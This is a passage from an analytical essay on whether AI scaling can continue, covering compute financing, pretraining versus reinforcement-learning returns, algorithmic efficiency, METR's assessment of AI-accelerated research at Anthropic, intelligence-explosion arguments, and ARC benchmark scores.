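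The usual reply is that rising revenue will pay for the compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Its compute spending reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Demand has also recently exceeded supply. Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages, and the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The technology analyst Benedict Evans compares AI spending to the roughly $600 billion the oil and gas industry invests every year, and thinks AI can justify its cost without becoming AGI.

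Lenders have been willing to finance compute ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had announced the project when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. A company created for the purpose is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term.

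That conclusion is convincing for the next year or two, but it comes from the borrower whose revenue was growing fastest, and most of the loans relied on a supplier's guarantee. It doesn't show that investors would provide trillions of dollars a year around 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast argued that they might, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year and AI that could replace them would be worth an enormous investment. But then AI would have to be capable of much of that work before investors paid for the largest runs, so scaling at the present rate into the 2030s may depend on AI already having many of the abilities that the extra compute is supposed to produce.

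### Whether growth can last long enough

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat sustained growth as the central question in the case for scaling. The paper is mostly about how AI might progress after AGI, from matching a person to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large organizations of people. Besides scaling, the paper covers new methods, groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI.

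Genewein and colleagues think scaling would probably produce superintelligence if it could continue. Given enough compute, a developer could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each much faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy was more intelligent than a person. So they suggest that the central question may be whether chips, energy and investment can keep growing through many more orders of magnitude. They leave that question open because how much companies can spend depends on what AI earns, which depends on how capable it becomes. They also note that governments might deliberately slow AI after an accident or a public backlash, a constraint that Epoch AI's forecast did not model.

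This argument assumes that AGI has already been built, so it doesn't show that scaling will produce it. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods need additions, such as continual learning, to reach AGI. However much more compute AGI requires, the growth rate greatly affects how long it takes to get that compute. If AGI required another thousandfold increase in training compute, developers would reach that level in a little over four years at fivefold growth a year, about 12 years at 1.8-fold, and about 15 years at 1.6-fold.

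## Did larger pretraining runs stop paying off, and what replaced them?

For about two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the training runs behind the best models grew surprisingly little. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. They would have used more than 50 times GPT-4's compute if they had kept up with the largest runs, which grew fivefold each year. Critics of scaling think bigger pretraining runs had stopped being worth the money, while supporters think developers had found a cheaper way to improve models with their chips.

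### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Employees who had used or tested it thought it handled language better but might be no better at coding. Within days, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, noted leaks about the same problem at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It compared pretraining to the combustion engine some fifteen years ago, when improvements had slowed but hybrid and electric cars were just reaching the market. The counterpart to the electric car was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024.

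OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points on Anthropic's ability index, so the extra pretraining did help. But in IT之家's figures, o1 beat both models even though it had the same loss as GPT-4o.

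GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. To illustrate why, it supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the later stages. The new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, for a total of $22 million. Tripling the later stages would add $4 million, while tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, and Epoch AI judged the cheaper option to be at least as useful. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a model that large take more time and compute, and competitors were catching up.

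A sensible company would therefore have paused even if bigger pretraining runs still improved models as much as ever. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". But this doesn't show that the improvements had held up. Altman had told staff in May 2024 to expect a model significantly better than the last flagship, and the employees who found Orion underwhelming were comparing it with GPT-4, not with reasoning models, so at least some of the disappointment came from the model itself.

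### What happened to pretraining in 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6. The extent to which developers have returned to larger runs is hard to check because they publish test scores and prices but seldom how much compute they used. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 154 on the organization's ability index. That made it a very strong model, but the score doesn't show how large its pretraining run was.

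The evidence about OpenAI's next big run, codenamed Spud, comes from a leaked memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* cites The Information's report that Altman told staff in March 2026 that pretraining had finished. OpenAI was also closing its video app, Sora, to free up computing capacity. One outside commenter guessed that Spud was about as large as GPT-4.5, and that what was new was having enough suitable hardware to do RL on a model of that size.

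More is public about GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's Jensen Huang backed up Brockman's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports plans to bring 400,000 online for whatever comes next. The number of chips doesn't give the amount of compute unless OpenAI also publishes how long they ran, and the 100,000 figure might cover RL as well as pretraining.

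The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10^27 operations to train, based on Anthropic's supply of compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* noted that this roughly matched the long-term trend. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate these figures. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations each, including ones that advanced the frontier, and many of them far below. Those models therefore used less than about five times GPT-4's compute and less than a fifth of Grok 4's. McCandlish said "most" and did not name Mythos, so it could be an exception, but Greenblatt's guess now looks about ten times too high.

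But pretraining did improve in 2026. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research, but doesn't separate the effects of research and compute. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little text to test on. Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that an artifact fully explains OpenAI's. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

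These results are strong evidence that pretraining had not reached a ceiling in 2024, but much weaker evidence that larger runs produce the gains. Anthropic apparently reached the frontier with runs of modest size, and a lower loss can also come from better data or a better architecture.

A gap between big runs does not necessarily mean that returns are poor. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, citing security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company can check either date.

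### How practice and longer reasoning raise scores

RL on checkable tasks works by comparing a model's attempts with one another. In a simple version, the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average score from each. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. RL therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and better pretraining increases the number of such problems.

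Long reasoning also lets a model do more computation before it answers. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately can't put extra work into a hard question. When it writes out its reasoning, each token adds another pass through the network. The text also stores intermediate results, which the model can check and correct. RL makes models better at reasoning this way because it rewards chains of reasoning that end in a right answer.

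Giving a model more time to think can improve its performance greatly. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about each hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

### What ScaleRL found

The closest thing to a published scaling law for RL comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes on mathematics problems and combined the best choices into one, which they called ScaleRL. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

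R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the level at which the curve flattens, M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value measured for ScaleRL, a run gets 80% of the possible gain at twice M, 94% at four times M and 99% at ten times M.

In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also tested which choices raise A and which mainly get the model there faster:

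| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% |
| A different rule for turning scores into updates | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Up to 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
| A larger model | A much higher ceiling; it beat the small model with a sixth of the RL compute |
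| Generating new attempts while the model is still updating | Much faster, with about the same ceiling |
| A different way of rescaling the scores | Little effect on either |

The division is less clear than it looks in the table. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the speed was mainly what changed, and the ceiling hardly moved. Several of the choices evidently fix overlapping problems. For instance, more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model once the other choices were in place, but it still helped a larger one.

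A is also the limit for only one model practicing repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 problems. A larger model or longer answers raised it, so it is not a ceiling on the method in the sense used so far. The experiments were small by current standards. A cluster the size of the one that trained Astra could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in about an hour. The curves may also be less reliable in other settings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well such curves predict later training depends on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

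### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, Ord argued that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. He based this on OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics contest. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fits this pattern: 10,000 times more RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%. As a rule of thumb, ten times more RL improved scores about as much as letting the model think three times longer.

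Ord then compared RL and inference scaling with pretraining. Each new generation of GPT used to take about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute brings a similar gain. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, the same gain would take a million times more RL compute.

Developers could scale up RL with little extra compute while it was a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains from RL that required little extra compute were nearly over and that, with pretraining stalled as well, longer reasoning was the only kind of scaling left. Unlike training,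 which developers pay for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

Ord attributes the difference to how often the model gets feedback. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. He estimates that RL therefore gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute.

Ord's numbers are less certain than his explanation. He measured the slopes on OpenAI charts with unlabeled compute axes, and all the charts came from one kind of mathematics test. His figures also conflict with Epoch AI's. If a millionfold increase in RL matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining, then tripling RL should match only about a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining, whereas Epoch AI thought it matched at least a threefold increase. Ord and Epoch AI may be counting different things, because RL makes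 long reasoning productive and Ord counts that benefit separately.

A reader objected that pretraining had not stalled, since GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of fixing real software bugs, and that OpenAI had just invested where returns were higher. Ord replied that he had expected more, because earlier jumps of that size had made whole sets of tests obsolete, while this one covered about half of a single test.

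Anthropic's ability index gives Ord some support. It rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but by only 6.5 from o1 to o3, even though Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute increased more than tenfold in the second step. But their larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to beat the smaller one, so the RL compute needed for a given gain isn't fixed, and better pretraining can reduce it. Ord's conclusion that only longer reasoning was left has also held up poorly, because pretraining loss began falling again within months.

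### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

If RL only brings out what pretraining has already put into a model, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Models did better after RL when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

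Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It gets about five right with one attempt at each, but nearly all of them with 128 attempts. Suppose RL then raises its chance to 90% on 80 of the problems and cuts it to zero on the other 20. The model now gets about 72 right with one attempt at each, but no number of attempts will get it past 80.

Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning on the hardest problems to check whether the original models had reached correct answers by guessing. The original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the RL methods of the time made models more reliable without widening what they could do. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, however, did add abilities.

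Later work found that RL's effect depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues saw the same narrowing in most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle that their model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also found that 12.7% of the model's answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the original model at the same question. But 16 attempts is a small sample, and a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all of them 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves by making rare strategies more common, without creating new ones.

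More RL may produce a different result. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of training led a small model to solution strategies beyond its original abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training tasks can do the same. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, and practice on easier ones can help it solve harder ones. Yue and colleagues themselves thought that more RL, or tasks in which the model interacts with its surroundings over many steps, might extend a model's abilities further.

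The difference between reliability and ability also matters less in long tasks, where errors compound. If RL raises a model's success rate per step from 50% to 95%, its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from about one in a million to 36%. The model could already do each step, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, this is a new ability. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems, RL could still add a great deal to what models accomplish.

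### A forecast that RL's boost would fade

In February 2026, a forecaster used much the same reasoning as Ord to predict how fast models' time horizons (the length of task they complete half the time) would grow. Since 2024, these horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every seven, or growing roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The forecaster thought RL had caused the speedup, which would fade once RL took up a sizable share of compute. They expected growth to begin slowing in 2026 and the seven-month doubling time to return fully in 2027.

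In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. At that rate, they grow about eightfold in 11 months, compared with only threefold if they double every seven months. The slowdown predicted for 2026 had therefore not appeared by then, though the prediction for 2027 remains open. The estimate is based on many models, so it might not yet reflect a slowdown in the last few months. One reader of the forecast had also noticed that when models had to succeed 80% of the time, growth seemed to have returned to its earlier pace after o3.

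The failed prediction is weaker evidence about RL than about overall progress. Pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, so the returns from RL may have shrunk as the forecaster expected while better pretraining made up the difference. RL also may not have caused the whole speedup. Epoch AI found that growth in its ability index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, about five months before o1 came out. Unless that estimated date is slightly too early, something else had already started to speed up progress.

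### One trend, or a series that runs out?

Believers in scaling can describe these years as a single trend in which developers kept moving compute to wherever it helped most. Critics can describe them as a series of S-shaped curves, with progress depending on someone finding a new method each time gains from the last one level off. Both descriptions fit the record, which doesn't show whether developers will keep finding new methods.

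The record counts against the strongest claim made in 2024, that more pretraining would bring no further gains. It also counts against the idea that size alone drives progress. GPT-4.5 was a much larger model that disappointed its makers, and the best Claude models of 2026 mostly came from runs smaller than Grok 4's. RL still produces gains, but once a developer spends as much on it as on pretraining, it no longer costs almost nothing, and the developer has to weigh more RL against everything else it could fund.

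A developer could learn much more by pretraining two models with the same methods and the same kind of data, one with ten times the compute of the other, and then giving both the same RL. If the larger model had a lower loss but was hardly more capable after RL, pretraining would be nearly exhausted as a source of ability. If it was much more capable, the pause of 2023 to 2025 was mostly due to cost.

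Another test would compare successive models using the same number of reasoning tokens. If the newer model's lead mostly disappeared, Ord would be right that recent progress came from using more reasoning tokens, and users would have to keep paying more for each further gain. If the lead remained, training would still be producing gains. Outsiders can already run this test on public models. The first test requires a developer that has a very large cluster, such as the 400,000 GPUs OpenAI is planning, and is willing to publish how much compute each model used.

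## Could better methods and AI-run research carry progress if compute slows?

If the best Claude models of 2026 mostly came from modest training runs, Anthropic must have got more out of each unit of compute than developers did a few years earlier. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which covers any change to the architecture, data or training method that achieves the same result with less compute. Models could keep improving this way after spending on chips leveled off, as long as the changes don't depend on growing compute.

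Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analyzed hundreds of models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

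Such figures could be too low, because they leave out progress that makes something possible for the first time and so has no earlier baseline for comparison. They could also be too high. Newer models tend to be bigger, so a statistical analysis can attribute gains from compute to better methods. One critic thinks correcting for this would cut the 22,000-fold estimate to about 2,200-fold, or about twofold per year.

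### The falling cost of a result

The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder competition.

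Better methods account for only part of the 13-fold fall. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 8.7 to explain. If methods improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a factor of 2.9 remains. Thinner profit margins and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, probably account for some of that. This split is rough because the threefold figure is for training models and the 13-fold figure is for running them.

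Distillation requires a larger model to exist first. It can make last year's best abilities cheap to use, but it doesn't usually create abilities that no model had before. Costs could therefore keep falling for a while after progress at the frontier had stopped. The savings help advance the frontier only if developers reinvest them, for instance by running more AI agents on research.

### Gains that depend on scale

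*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to work out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together made the transformer 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap. Even with an allowance for inventions the researchers couldn't test, the total gain at this model size was less than 100-fold.

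Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues increased the scale. As they pushed the loss lower, the LSTM went from needing 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to needing 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. At 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers (352-fold) and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data (3.7-fold).

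An invention can become more valuable with scale if it changes the slope of the scaling law. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.04) under an old method and as C^(−0.05) under a new one, where C is compute. To match the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.05/0.04), or C^1.25, so the new method's advantage grows as C^0.25. With a thousand times more compute, the advantage is 5.6 times larger. A researcher who tracked efficiency by date would record this as steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything new.

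In this example, the advantage grows 1.5-fold a year if compute grows fivefold a year, but only 1.12-fold if compute grows 1.6-fold. So if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, when developers would need it most.

But Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, so their figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes of slope in its data and found them negligible. That study used real models of many sizes but, unlike Gundlach and colleagues, couldn't isolate one change at a time.

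*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests another explanation. Developers may have come up with methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would presumably look harder for methods that help at a fixed size.

The same paper gives an extreme version of dependence on scale. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that ability equals A × T. The extreme version is:

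ability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, ability is 100 under either formula. Improving the algorithms tenfold raises it to 1,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second. If the second is right, even many new ideas from AI researchers would not raise ability until developers had more chips. The modest training runs behind the Claude models of 2026 suggest that developers have not reached the point where better algorithms are useless without more compute.

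### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI might also speed up the search for better methods. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and measures of algorithmic efficiency. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

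METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own ability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make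 the later speedup look larger.

Three unreleased models newer than Claude Mythos, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But training compute could still have kept growing at its earlier rate and contributed as much as before, while something else caused the speedup.

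METR also did not see limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data as a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But its view had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Its index also favors tasks with checkable answers, so faster growth on it might not carry over to open-ended work.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. That evidence would help show whether better methods can make up for slower growth in compute. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work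 harder to check. He defended them because, he said, the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI mostly worked as an assistant and could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI's help they were now trying many more.

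Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that researchers' total output has more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

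More output per researcher does not bring an equal increase in progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling effective labor makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Twelve times as much labor would make it 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. So either the staff overestimate their gains, or work on models involves more waiting than the formula accounts for.

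In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the same formula to challenge the 80% figure. Faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If labor and research compute both double, progress doubles, but labor accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

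METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this objection, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of how it divided its compute, but the spending figures make the argument plausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, though part of that pays for serving customers. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes skeptics with similar doubts, who think Anthropic's progress comes from spending that is growing even faster.

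### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Some researchers expect AI that contributes to research to help produce AI that contributes more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the results. Such systems might build better successors, which would then do the same. If software improvements alone could sustain this cycle, progress could speed up enormously without new chips.

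In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps improve itself, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement leads to another r times as large, and the loop sustains itself only if r is at least one. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2. If r is 0.2, an initial gain of one unit leads to 0.2 more, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25, so the loop adds at most a quarter to what researchers would have achieved anyway.

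Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's reasons for thinking the feedback is weak. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Ideas get harder to find, so each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace also takes exponentially more compute and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

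The best reply to that last point is METR's assessment, which came out less than six weeks later. It relied partly on unreleased models, which Naam could not have taken into account. But the estimate of 1.4 for all developers is much closer to his view than the estimate for Anthropic alone. Even a true doubling wouldn't mean the loop sustains itself. In the simple version, r = 0.5 gives a total of two, which is a lot of extra progress, but the loop still dies out without human researchers and new chips. METR's finding suggests that Naam underestimated the feedback, but it doesn't refute his conclusion.

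Noahpinion also quotes a reply from Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both, a very persistent system can find many results that people have overlooked. Models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so a weak record at research today might not last. The comparison is fair for much of the coding and analysis, but testing a training method at full size may take a run that costs millions of dollars, while a computer can check a proof cheaply.

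Training time is another constraint. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time between generations of AI rapidly approaches zero. That can't happen while each generation needs months of training. This rules out only the most extreme outcome, because growth could still be faster than exponential.

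### Progress with less new compute

If progress speeds up while training compute grows no faster than before, scaling can't be the only cause. METR's finding is therefore a problem for AI forecasts based only on the compute trend, whether they assume the trend will continue or end. But the finding doesn't show that progress would continue without more compute, because Anthropic was buying more throughout the period.

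Greenblatt's formula implies, roughly, that if research compute grew 1.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, effective research labor would have to grow an additional 2.1-fold a year to keep progress on the same path. AI might well provide that. If better methods cut the compute needed to run a model of a given ability to a third each year, a fixed stock of chips could run three times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. But those researchers would compete with experiments for the same chips, and the formula assumes that labor can always substitute for compute. If promising ideas need tests of a certain size, more researchers would only add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

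Those tests can be small only if small runs can identify the inventions that matter at scale. The transformer had a modest advantage over the LSTM in the smallest runs by Gundlach and colleagues, so a researcher who tested it at one small size would have badly underrated it. But the team detected the difference in slope using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. AI researchers could similarly test thousands of ideas at several small sizes and save the large runs for those with the steepest slopes. Better methods could then keep compensating for slower growth in compute, provided that the slopes measured in small models hold in large ones.

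## Are there abilities that more scale does not reach?

More compute and better methods help only if current methods can produce the missing abilities. Critics have named many abilities they thought were out of reach, usually because the best models of the time did badly on some test. Several of those claims are now old enough to check.

### Novel puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC tests so that a system could not do well just by recalling its training data. He doubted that larger language models would solve them, because he thought such models mostly retrieve patterns they have learned.

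Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. The solver must discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. At launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

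The scores below for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the Claude score is in his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Setup | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Standard | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Standard | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
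| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | Leading models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, the adapted setup carries over the model's reasoning from one move to the next. That is arguably fair if products like ChatGPT do the same. But OpenAI's launch chart compared GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score with older models' scores from less favorable conditions. The change of setup raised Astra's score by 30 points without altering the model's parameters, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Astra on the standard setup.

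Leading models went from scoring almost nothing to earning most of the available points in eight months. ARC Prize called this a real step forward in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

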